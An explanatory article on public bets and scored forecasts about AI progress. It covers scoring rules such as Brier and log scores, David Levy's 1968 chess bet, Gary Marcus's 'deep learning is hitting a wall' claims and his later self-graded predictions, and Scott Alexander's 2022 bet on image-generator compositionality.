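# Bets and scored predictions between AI trend extrapolators and skeptics

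## How a dispute about AI becomes a bet or a scored forecast

Bets and scored forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions with a date, a stated outcome and a way to settle who was right. Since about 2021, people who disagree about the pace of AI have made many of them in public. Trend extrapolators forecast mainly by extending measured trends in the computing power used for training, scores on standard tests, and the length of task a system can finish. Skeptics doubt that these trends will continue, or doubt that they measure what matters, and it makes a difference which doubt a particular skeptic holds.

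Extrapolators put much of their trust in scaling, which means improving a model by training it with more data and computing power rather than by changing its basic design. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that its prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training grows. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Prediction error doesn't directly show how useful a model is, so researchers track ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare systems. One benchmark, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Benchmark scores have mostly risen with scale too, but less smoothly, and they flatten near the top because no system can score above 100%.

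The argument for extending a trend line is that it has already held through many changes of technique, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect a bend now. Its weakness is that the forecaster must choose which line to extend. A few noisy data points may fit both a six-month and a one-year doubling time, but over two years the first gives sixteenfold growth and the second only fourfold.

Some skeptics argue that a system that learns to predict text picks up statistical regularities, and that reliable reasoning needs some further component that more data will not supply. Others point to failures in use. For example, a chatbot that does well on a law exam may still invent a precedent in a real court filing. A third group cites the field's history of overpromising. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, accused Musk of having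 "misled the public about how far we still have to go" toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Vivek Wadhwa is a technology entrepreneur, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known skeptic in these disputes. To support a forecast, their argument needs a base rate, the fraction of all such claims that came true, and a collection of broken promises leaves out the claims that came true on time.

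The two sides can agree on every published number and still disagree about what the numbers mean. A bet on next year's MMLU score would test whether the trend in scores continues. A skeptic who thinks MMLU rewards memorized exam answers could lose that bet and still hold that view.

### Four kinds of record

The simplest way to record such a dispute is a money bet between two named people. The stake discourages careless claims, and the odds give some indication of each side's confidence. But a bet usually covers one proposition, and it exists only because two people disagreed about that proposition strongly enough to stake money on it. Many critics never bet, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how sure they are. Money due in ten years is also a weak incentive today. To help with this, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a public challenge to people who expected AGI soon,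 included the option of a series of two-year contracts, repeated until the final date.

On forecasting platforms, many people answer the same question. Users of Metaculus enter probabilities and earn points, and the site combines their answers into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Manifold is a play-money market where the price of a "yes" share is treated as the crowd's probability. Bets can also become platform questions, such as Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Brundage is an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

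In tournaments and surveys, organizers ask a chosen group the same questions at about the same time. This makes people's forecasts easier to compare than scattered bets. It also lets organizers compare AI experts with superforecasters, generalists identified by their strong records in earlier tournaments. Survey organizers usually only collect the answers, but anyone can score them later if the questions included dates.

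Finally, in a self-graded list, one person publishes dated predictions and grades them when the dates arrive. A long list can yield more data than a lifetime of bets. But the same person chooses, words and grades the predictions, so readers have to check how they were graded as well as the results.

### Resolution criteria

Each kind of record depends on resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who wins a bet or settle a forecast question. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, had to turn "crash" into something checkable by the end of 2026. They settled on three conditions, of which two must hold:

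- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Anyone with the accounts can apply these criteria, but they leave out much of what people mean by a crash. If share prices halved while revenue held up, Abramovitch, who bet against a crash, would still win. The two bettors admit that such criteria are hard to write, because many possible measures can move for reasons unrelated to a crash. Each change that makes a bet easier to check also moves it further from the original dispute, so the loser can usually argue that the result didn't settle it.

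Loose wording makes a bet hard to settle. One line of the offer to people with short AGI timelines was about Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one "major mistake" per 100,000 miles, which nobody can judge until "major mistake" is defined. The offer therefore gave full details in a column beside its short task descriptions. On Manifold, the user who opened a question normally decides whether its criteria were met. On Metaculus, staff and moderators decide, and they can close a question as "ambiguous" when the facts stay unclear or as "annulled" when the question itself is defective.

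### Odds as probabilities

Odds translate into an implied probability, the chance of winning at which a bet breaks even. Someone who risks an amount *r* to win an amount *w*, with probability *p* of winning, expects to gain *pw* − (1 − *p*)*r*. Setting that to zero gives

*p* = *r* / (*r* + *w*).

In the bet described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage risks 20 to win 2 against Marcus, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 20/22, or about 91%. In the crash bet, Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash and collects $25,000 if there is one, so he breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5/30, or 16.67%, the figure both bettors give.

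Betting odds imply only the minimum confidence each side needs, and the two minimums can be far apart. A person who gives 10-to-1 odds ought to think the chance of winning is above 91%, while the person who takes the other side needs to think only that an upset is more than 9% likely. An upset would therefore count heavily against the first bettor's stated view, but the second bettor can lose and still have been reasonable. Remmelt, likewise, can lose without having been wrong to think a crash was 20% likely. Bettors also care about publicity, the charity that gets the money, or the fun of betting, which makes the odds a less reliable guide to what they believe.

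### Scoring a probability

A platform or tournament scores the stated probability itself. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

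The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so a higher score is better.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
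| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier score and the log score treat forecasts near 0% or 100% differently. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99.9% gets almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 99%, and that score cannot exceed 1. The log score drops from −4.6 for the 99% forecast to −6.9 for the 99.9% forecast, and it has no lower limit.

The log score and the Brier score are both "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, which scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Someone who knows that a fair die shows a six one time in six would average 0.72 under this rule by saying 17% and 0.80 by saying 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, where higher is also better, saying 17% averages −0.45 and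 saying 5% averages −0.54. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 70% for an event with a 70% chance averages 0.21, while 90% averages 0.25 and 100% averages 0.30.

Raw scores still mislead when people answer different questions, because some questions are easier than others. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes leaderboards that rank people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. The Peer score on Metaculus similarly averages the difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Metaculus also weights each forecast by how long it stood, so a skeptic who changes their mind a week before the deadline gains very little from the change.

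### Why one result settles so little

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance occur. Calibration can only be judged over a set of forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't. Suppose an extrapolator gives an event a 70% chance, a skeptic gives it 40%, and it happens. The extrapolator gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.36. But the event was only 1.75 times as likely under the extrapolator's forecast as under the skeptic's, so a reader who began undecided between them should now favor the extrapolator by about 64 to 36. Metaculus calls scores on individual questions "not very informative".

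Ten results are weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. If the true chance of each event is only 50%, seven or more will still happen about 17% of the time. These figures assume independent questions, but AI questions often aren't independent. One year of strong AI progress can push a dozen benchmarks past their thresholds together. Metaculus adjusts the weight of tournament questions it finds highly correlated, and readers should make a similar adjustment when judging anyone's list of predictions.

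A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If half of the events on a list happen, someone who gave every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones. A single outcome can count heavily against an extreme claim, such as a 99% forecast of an event that doesn't happen.

### David Levy's chess bet

The bet that best shows the effect of a deadline dates from August 1968. At a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, in a friendly game. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, and their host, the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side.

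Levy later described the terms in an interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). He was earning £895 a year, so the original stake was more than half his salary. The deadline was the end of August 1978, and nobody wrote anything down. Seymour Papert of MIT and the chess programmer Ed Kozdrowicki later bet £250 each, and Michie raised his share, which brought the total to £1,250. Papert had wanted to bet on five years, but Levy talked him into ten because he thought five would be unfair to Papert. The bet was at even odds, which implies a 50% probability, although Levy felt certain he would win.

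The terms of the bet were never written down, so they have changed in later accounts. According to ChessBase's *Computer chess history*, the researchers predicted that a computer would beat the world champion, which is much harder than beating Levy.

Levy defended the bet in Toronto against Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program that ran on a mainframe. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records a draw, two wins, a loss and a win, 3½–1½ to Levy. He had worked out that the program could look only a short distance ahead, so he made slow moves whose effects came later than it could calculate. In the fourth game he tried sharp tactical play as an experiment, and the program won. Three of the four losers of the bet paid, and Levy's 1979 letter, reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, names Kozdrowicki as the one who had not. As Levy remembered it, McCarthy wrote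 that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win and the actual progress had come from "brute force", meaning the search of enormous numbers of positions.

Levy took another five-year bet, for $1,000, and won it by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then stopped betting because he expected programs to overtake him, and he put up $1,000 toward a prize for the first one to beat him. Also in 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. In December 1989 Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0 in London, as he had predicted. In a post quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, the machine's operator recalled that the bookmakers' odds had strongly favored Levy.

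Levy's record as a skeptic is mixed. In 1973 he wrote that he would win the bet in 1978 and would still win if it ran another ten years, and he was right on both counts. In the same passage he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged to science fiction, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov. McCarthy was right that a computer would eventually beat Levy, but he expected it within ten years and it took twenty-one, so he lost the bet and paid. With a deadline of 1990 instead of 1978, he would have won on the same progress in computer chess.

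## The 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

Gary Marcus gave AI skeptics their best-known slogan in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in the science magazine Nautilus on March 10, 2022. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, trains neural networks to find patterns in large numbers of examples. Neural networks are programs made of many layers of simple connected units. Marcus had already written in *Deep Learning*, a 2018 appraisal, that the method "may well be approaching a wall". In 2022 the phrase drew ridicule from leading figures in the field, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger language model than GPT-3.

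Critics quote the title as a failed forecast, while Marcus maintains that the essay was right. The disagreement lasts partly because the essay contains several claims, few of them with a date.

### What Marcus argued

Marcus opened with a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 AI had not replaced a single radiologist. He argued that this was because deep learning works best when rough results are good enough, as when a phone searches for a photo of a rabbit. He said it does badly on cases that differ from its training examples, and that in medicine or driving, mistakes on those cases can kill someone. One of his examples was a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognize a person in the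 road holding up a stop sign.

He argued that language models had the same weakness. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had given GPT-3 a story about someone with a bad cold who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

Marcus had two objections to scaling. First, the curves that OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 measured how well a model predicts words, which in his view is different from understanding them. Second, the curves were only observations, like the trend in computer chips known as Moore's law, and could stop holding at any time. He also suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". As evidence he cited DeepMind's work on models larger than GPT-3, where extra size helped less with toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.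 He also cited a Google paper that, as he read it, showed that larger models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy.

His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the older approach in which a program stores information as explicit symbols and applies rules to them. A program with the rule *x* = *y* + 2 gets the right answer for any *y*, including numbers it has never met. A network that has only seen examples of the rule offers no such guarantee. Researchers call combinations of the two approaches hybrid or neurosymbolic systems. Marcus gave four reasons to want them:

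- Much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form.
- Deep learning still struggled with arithmetic.
- Symbols are better suited to complex reasoning and to formal checks that a program is correct.
- Nobody can easily see why a neural network gives the answer it does.

He could also point to a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, in which a purely symbolic program outscored the best deep-learning entries by three to one. The result was good evidence about the methods of 2021, but it couldn't show whether larger networks would close the gap.

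The only forecast in the essay with a deadline was Hinton's. Marcus set no deadlines for his own claims, and he hedged the one about diminishing returns with "may" and "perhaps". The title was unhedged and was the easiest part to test, because a wall in 2022 should have been visible in the next generation of models.

### Scott Alexander's reply and the test questions

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the most detailed reply in *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022. He had just agreed to a bet with a reader about image generators, and he used Marcus's record to explain why. As Alexander saw it, Marcus would show that a new model failed at some simple task and say the task needed real intelligence. A year or two later, a larger model would do the task, and Marcus would find a slightly harder one.

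Alexander tested this by taking nine of Marcus's published prompts that GPT-2 had failed and running them, word for word, on an improved version of GPT-3. Some answers were hard to grade, and the model got between five and seven right depending on how strict he was. For example, it completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Alexander thought reasonable because Americans don't usually tell each other that they speak fluent English. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version scored 4.5 out of six.

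In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that the models had improved and that some of his examples no longer worked. But he said that his claim was about whole classes of failure, such as physical or social reasoning, and that anyone could still find new failures in each class. Davis pointed out that Alexander had used only questions that the older models got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the newer one had started to get wrong. Language models also answer partly at random, so the test could show a gain without any real improvement. A model that gets each question right half the time will get about half of its old failures right on a second attempt. When Davis reran the full set of questions that he and Marcus had used on GPT-3, he found a much smaller gain, and the newer model did worse on some questions.

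*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had correctly answered all fifteen questions in Alexander's post. Commenters objected that the questions had been public for years and might have been in its training data. Others replied that the public pages mostly showed wrong answers, and one got equally good results after rewording a couple of the questions. A larger set of unpublished questions would have settled the point. The March post also asked Marcus for new prompts that GPT-4 would fail and GPT-5 would still mostly fail, which was a fair way to test whether he had found a lasting class of failure.

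Marcus had offered Alexander a bet of his own, that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day if OpenAI gave them full access. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander turned it down because he expected the same thing. They disagreed about what the failures meant. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. He argued that if GPT-3, a thousand times smaller than the brain, reasons badly but better than GPT-2, a hundred thousand times smaller, its mistakes are weak evidence that size will never be enough. Marcus thought the improvement came from more examples of how people use words, and that no quantity of them would produce a model of the world.

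Alexander then wrote down five predictions with probabilities:

- Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission (97%).
- Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning (66%).
- The first system that most people agree is AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 (90%).
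- It will also need no major shift toward the neurosymbolic methods that Marcus favors (66%).
- It will need no major shift of any kind (40%).

The last three predictions are nested, so they also imply Alexander's probabilities for the alternatives. He gave 24% to AGI that grows out of deep learning but needs the kind of addition Marcus proposed, and 60% to AGI needing some major change beyond scaling. Marcus also thought such a change was probably needed, answering the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so."

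The first of Alexander's predictions has come true. In early 2025 Marcus acknowledged one more "huge advance" since his essay. Alexander's 97% forecast gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009, but Marcus had never predicted otherwise, so the result doesn't show whose view was more accurate.

### How Marcus has reread the essay

Marcus has reviewed the essay several times. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, published on its second anniversary, he went through about twenty of its statements and marked most of them "still true". He called the essay "right on the money" and said he would only update the examples and soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them. Many of the statements he marked, such as the one about hype in AI, described the field in 2022, so they are weak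 evidence of his ability to forecast.

By early 2025 Marcus had better evidence. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months … have vindicated "Deep learning is hitting a wall"*, he noted that prominent people in the industry now accepted that scaling laws were not laws of nature, and that no company had produced a model worthy of the name GPT-5. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, would work, but pointed out that it still invented facts and made reasoning errors, the two weaknesses he had warned about.

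In May 2026, Marcus told readers on X that they had misremembered the essay. He said he had never written about AI's upper limits, only that scaling language models would not lead to AGI without symbolic tools (Marcus, 2026). This describes most of the essay fairly, but it leaves out the passage on diminishing returns, where he suggested that the limits might already have arrived.

### The four claims, separately

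The prediction that progress would stall has not come true. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. The best score rose 24 points in the 29 months after GPT-4 and another 17 in the next 13 months. These gains rule out a general halt, though they wouldn't persuade a skeptic who thinks benchmarks don't measure what matters.

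A narrower version of the claim held up better. By late 2024 many researchers thought that simply training larger models had begun to yield smaller gains. Willison (2024), a software developer with a widely read blog, summarized an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on the lack of a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. The industry's attention had moved to inference scaling, which gives a trained model more computing time to work on each answer. Four days later Willison (2024) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that the talk of a wall was true "in a very narrow sense" but that these new techniques meant scaling was continuing. Marcus saw early that gains from size could fade, but he made his claim too soon, since the advance that he himself calls huge came after his 2022 essay.

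The claim that scaling alone will not give AGI has no deadline, and AI companies no longer run the experiment that would test it. They now combine larger models with other kinds of training, longer computation at the time of use, and software tools. Clark counts the extra computation as scaling, while Marcus counts it as a new technique, and therefore as proof that the old one wasn't enough. Neither side had defined "scaling alone" precisely enough in 2022 to say who is right.

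Expert opinion has mostly favored Marcus on this claim. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, about three quarters of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That December, after NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, Marcus wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that the research community had "finally started to come around". But a survey of researchers' expectations can't show that they are right. It is also unclear how many of them ever held the view Marcus attacked. Alexander, who was arguing for scaling, gave it only a 40% chance.

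**Hallucination will persist.** Language models hallucinate when they fluently state invented facts. In the essay, Marcus wrote that researchers had found no convincing way to stop models from producing misinformation, and in later lists he predicted that the problem would continue. So far it has, and at the end of 2025 he observed that GPT-5 had not solved it. But his prediction is true whether a model invents one fact in five or one in five thousand, and that difference is what matters to most users. To be informative, the prediction needed an error rate and a date. Particular errors have often gone away. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* repeats a task that ChatGPT had failed when Marcus tried it, making a table of the American states. GPT-4o left some out, while o1, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, listed all fifty.

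**Hybrids will be needed.** Marcus's best example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. After its source code leaked, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) about a 3,167-line file at its center. The file consists largely of hand-written if-then rules, with 486 branch points, that run in a fixed, predictable way. Marcus considered this classical symbolic AI and concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

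Claude Code clearly combines a neural network with symbolic code, but the leaked file can't show how much of its ability comes from each part. Finding out would require testing different models with the same surrounding software, and different software with the same model. Programmers credit both in their accounts. Fowler, in *November Inflection*, dates the turning point to late 2025, when Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 became available inside Claude Code's existing framework, and he quotes Willison's view that small improvements in the models had suddenly opened up much harder coding problems. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, reports that by February 2026 engineers at major technology companies were saying they had stopped writing code.

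Marcus's definition of neurosymbolic is also very broad. He counts a language model that calls a code interpreter, because ordinary code is symbolic. As he pointed out in 2022, almost all software is symbolic in that sense, so nearly any useful product built around a neural network would qualify. Alexander's fourth prediction was stricter, because it asked whether AGI would need a paradigm shift centered on deliberately added neurosymbolic systems. People deliberately added Claude Code's rules, so Marcus can reasonably argue that Claude Code supports his view, but whether the rules amount to a paradigm shift is an open question.

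Marcus doesn't think hybrid systems are enough. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he welcomed a 2026 study in which a hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than the system it was compared with, but added that the hybrid was built for one purpose and that the approach was "just a starting point".

### Seven predictions for GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, a few months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, made a more checkable set of claims. He expected GPT-4 to amaze people and to eclipse ChatGPT completely. He then predicted that:

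- it would still make stupid errors that nobody could fully anticipate;
- its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would remain unreliable, and so would its medical advice;
- hallucinations would remain common and easy to induce;
- other programs would not be able to rely on its output;
- it would not be AGI, and without outside help it couldn't beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, or reliably drive a car;
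- making it follow human values would remain an unsolved problem;
- within a decade, attention would move from scaling language models to combining them with other methods.

Two years later, Marcus wrote in *Review of past predictions* that the list had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh item still pending. On the whole, that is a reasonable verdict on GPT-4. The fourth item has held up worst, because coding agents work by constantly passing a language model's output to other programs. Marcus can reply that Claude Code needs its hand-written rules because the model's output isn't dependable.

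The list's bigger weakness is that almost nobody disputed its predictions. Alexander had already said that he expected GPT-4 to have many flaws. The list also couldn't measure progress. Marcus republished it in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, with "GPT-4" changed to "GPT-5" and a few lines trimmed. If both lists came true, they would show that certain problems had persisted through two generations of models, but not how much better the second generation was.

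### The yearly lists

Marcus had predicted that in 2024 companies would converge on models at GPT-4's level, with no GPT-5, a price war, little lasting advantage for anyone, no robust solution to hallucinations, limited corporate adoption and modest profits. In his review he judged all seven predictions "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced that December but not released.

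OpenAI did not release anything called GPT-5 in 2024, though many people had expected it to. But it made large advances in mathematics and programming with o1 and o3. Marcus had used GPT-5 as his yardstick, so his prediction was correct as worded. Someone who took him to mean that 2024 would bring no major advance would mark him wrong. Marcus judged himself more harshly on funding, admitting that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, but it did, at a valuation above $150 billion.

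Marcus's list for 2025 was longer, with 25 predictions sorted into high, medium and low confidence. At the end of the year he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" meant about 90%, he should have expected roughly 15, so his labels look well calibrated. However, he scored the predictions himself, and nobody can calculate a Brier score because he never gave numerical probabilities.

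The seventeen predictions were also easier than they look. Copyright lawsuits were almost certain to continue all year. Four others, on unreliable models, hallucinations, reasoning errors and undependable agents, were versions of a single judgment and would probably have succeeded or failed together. His first prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2025, contrary to Elon Musk's forecast. Most forecasters agreed that it wouldn't. On Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, a page of questions drawn from his list, forecasters at one point gave AGI in 2025 a 4% chance. Someone certain it wouldn't arrive would have beaten that forecast by only 0.04 on the log score.

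Marcus differed more from the crowd where he was less sure. Metaculus users gave a 75% chance that a "GPT-5 level" model would appear by the end of 2025. Marcus had suggested, with low confidence, that there might be none. He meant that no model would make a huge leap across the board that the wider community would recognize. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and he called it underwhelming. He has a case under a strict reading of "huge, across the board", but the criterion depends on a consensus that nobody measured. He had also written, with medium confidence, that 2025 could well be the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but they kept rising.

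For 2026 Marcus again predicted no AGI, and he extended that prediction through 2027. He also expected household robots to remain mostly demonstrations, work on neurosymbolic systems and world models (systems that represent how their surroundings behave) to increase, and a backlash against AI to become an issue in the American midterm elections. He didn't say what would make AI an election issue or how to measure the increase in work on those systems, although Claude Code, as he interprets it, would count toward that increase.

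His prediction about the bubble is the hardest to test. He wrote that people would look back on 2025 as its peak and as the time when Wall Street began to lose confidence, but that valuations "may go up before they fall". Higher prices in 2026 therefore can't refute it, and a crash several years later could still seem to confirm it. He also predicted that this list would be less accurate than the last one, because the field had become more open to new ideas and so harder to forecast.

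## The 2022 bet on whether image generators would follow complex instructions

The bet behind Scott Alexander's argument with Marcus was about AI image generation. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into an image. It could draw an astronaut riding a horse in almost any style, but it often failed when a prompt described several objects in a particular arrangement. The ability it lacked is called compositionality, which means working out a whole from its parts and how they fit together. For example, "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" contain the same words, so a system that ignores word order can't tell them apart.

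### How DALL-E 2 failed

Alexander ran into the problem while designing stained-glass windows, which he described in Astral Codex Ten's *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*. One design called for a woman in a library with a raven holding a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 drew libraries with stained-glass windows in them and left the key out of the raven's mouth. When he added a reindeer to a window of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, DALL-E 2 dressed Brahe like Santa Claus. Alexander concluded that every object in a scene affected everything else in it, including the style.

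DALL-E 2's errors came partly from the way it processed text. It relied on a network trained to match captions with images. A caption's words, regardless of order, are usually enough to pick the right image, so this training did little to teach the network which word modifies which. Google's Imagen, announced in May 2022, processed prompts with a language model trained on ordinary text. This gave some support to Alexander's guess that "a slightly better language model" would fix most of the errors, perhaps with "a few months of future research".

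In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus argued that Imagen had the same weakness. It failed in all four published attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, but a Google scientist got the picture by rewording the request. Marcus inferred that Imagen could draw the scene but didn't understand the plain sentence. These systems treated a phrase as a string of words and had no step for working out its grammatical structure, so he thought it was wishful to expect them to be fully sensitive to that structure.

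### The terms

A reader called Vitor objected to Alexander's optimism in the comments. He thought the errors showed that the program had no internal model of the world, and he called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could achieve it without also solving AI in general. Alexander offered him $100 that some program would draw the woman, the raven and the key in stained glass before 2025. Vitor asked for a broader test, with three successes out of five prompts of similar complexity. Alexander then set out five in the comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, which asked for these pictures:

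- in stained glass, a woman in a library who has a raven on her shoulder, and the raven has a key in its mouth;
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat;
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox, with lipstick on the fox;
- as pixel art, a farmer who is holding a red basketball inside a cathedral.

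On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator available, and they would use it to make ten images for each prompt. A prompt passed if at least one of its ten images was "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three passes to win. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for his essays on scaling, would settle any disagreement.

Each side staked $100 under the original terms, and Alexander asked Vitor for that amount in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Surge AI, a company that later examined the images, instead gave Alexander's prize as $3,000. Because the stakes were equal, each bettor needed a 50% chance of winning to break even.

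Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test much easier than it looks. If a program draws each scene correctly one time in ten and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image on each prompt, and about a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts. Vitor realized soon after agreeing that counting only the best image favored Alexander, but he didn't try to withdraw.

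### Imagen and the early claim of victory

Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. The public couldn't use Imagen, but a Google employee who read his blog got permission to run the prompts. Imagen would not generate people, so the prompts asked for robots instead, a change the original terms didn't mention. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander gave Imagen three passes, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. Parti, another Google generator, got two, and DALL-E 2 and the newer Stable Diffusion got none. His grading was generous, since only a little hat marked the robot as a farmer. He took Imagen's improvement as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" could be enough for compositionality, but he didn't claim that Imagen had fully mastered it.

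Readers disputed the result, and Surge AI, which pays people to rate the output of AI systems, ran its own evaluation. It first showed people the images and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the guesses put the bell on the llama's tail or mentioned a cathedral. Ten raters then compared the images with their prompts. Nine thought the best cat picture matched. They split five to five on the best llama picture, in which a globe near the animal's rear might have been a bell. None thought the basketball player looked like a farmer. Surge AI counted one clear pass, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

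Surge AI also asked 20 raters to compare Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's, without telling them which program made which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. Imagen was probably the better program, but Alexander's scores of three and zero exaggerated the gap.

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, objected that the test used too few prompts (five), allowed too many attempts at each (ten), and let Alexander try several programs and declare victory on the best result. Marcus recommended Winoground, a benchmark of 1,600 items in which a system has to match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. People scored about 90% on it, while none of the models that its creators tested did much better than chance. Winoground would have given a far more reliable measurement, but it tests whether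 a system can match pictures to captions, which is a different skill from drawing them. Alexander replied that Google hadn't snookered him, because he had begged for the test himself. He stood by his claim of "some evidence" but accepted that Marcus had a fair point about how much anyone can conclude from five examples.

### DALL-E 3 and the forecast for 2023

In December 2022 Metaculus opened a question on whether an image model would win the bet during 2023 to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI. The question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), drew 85 forecasters and had a Community Prediction of 90%. According to Alexander, prediction market users put the chance at 62%.

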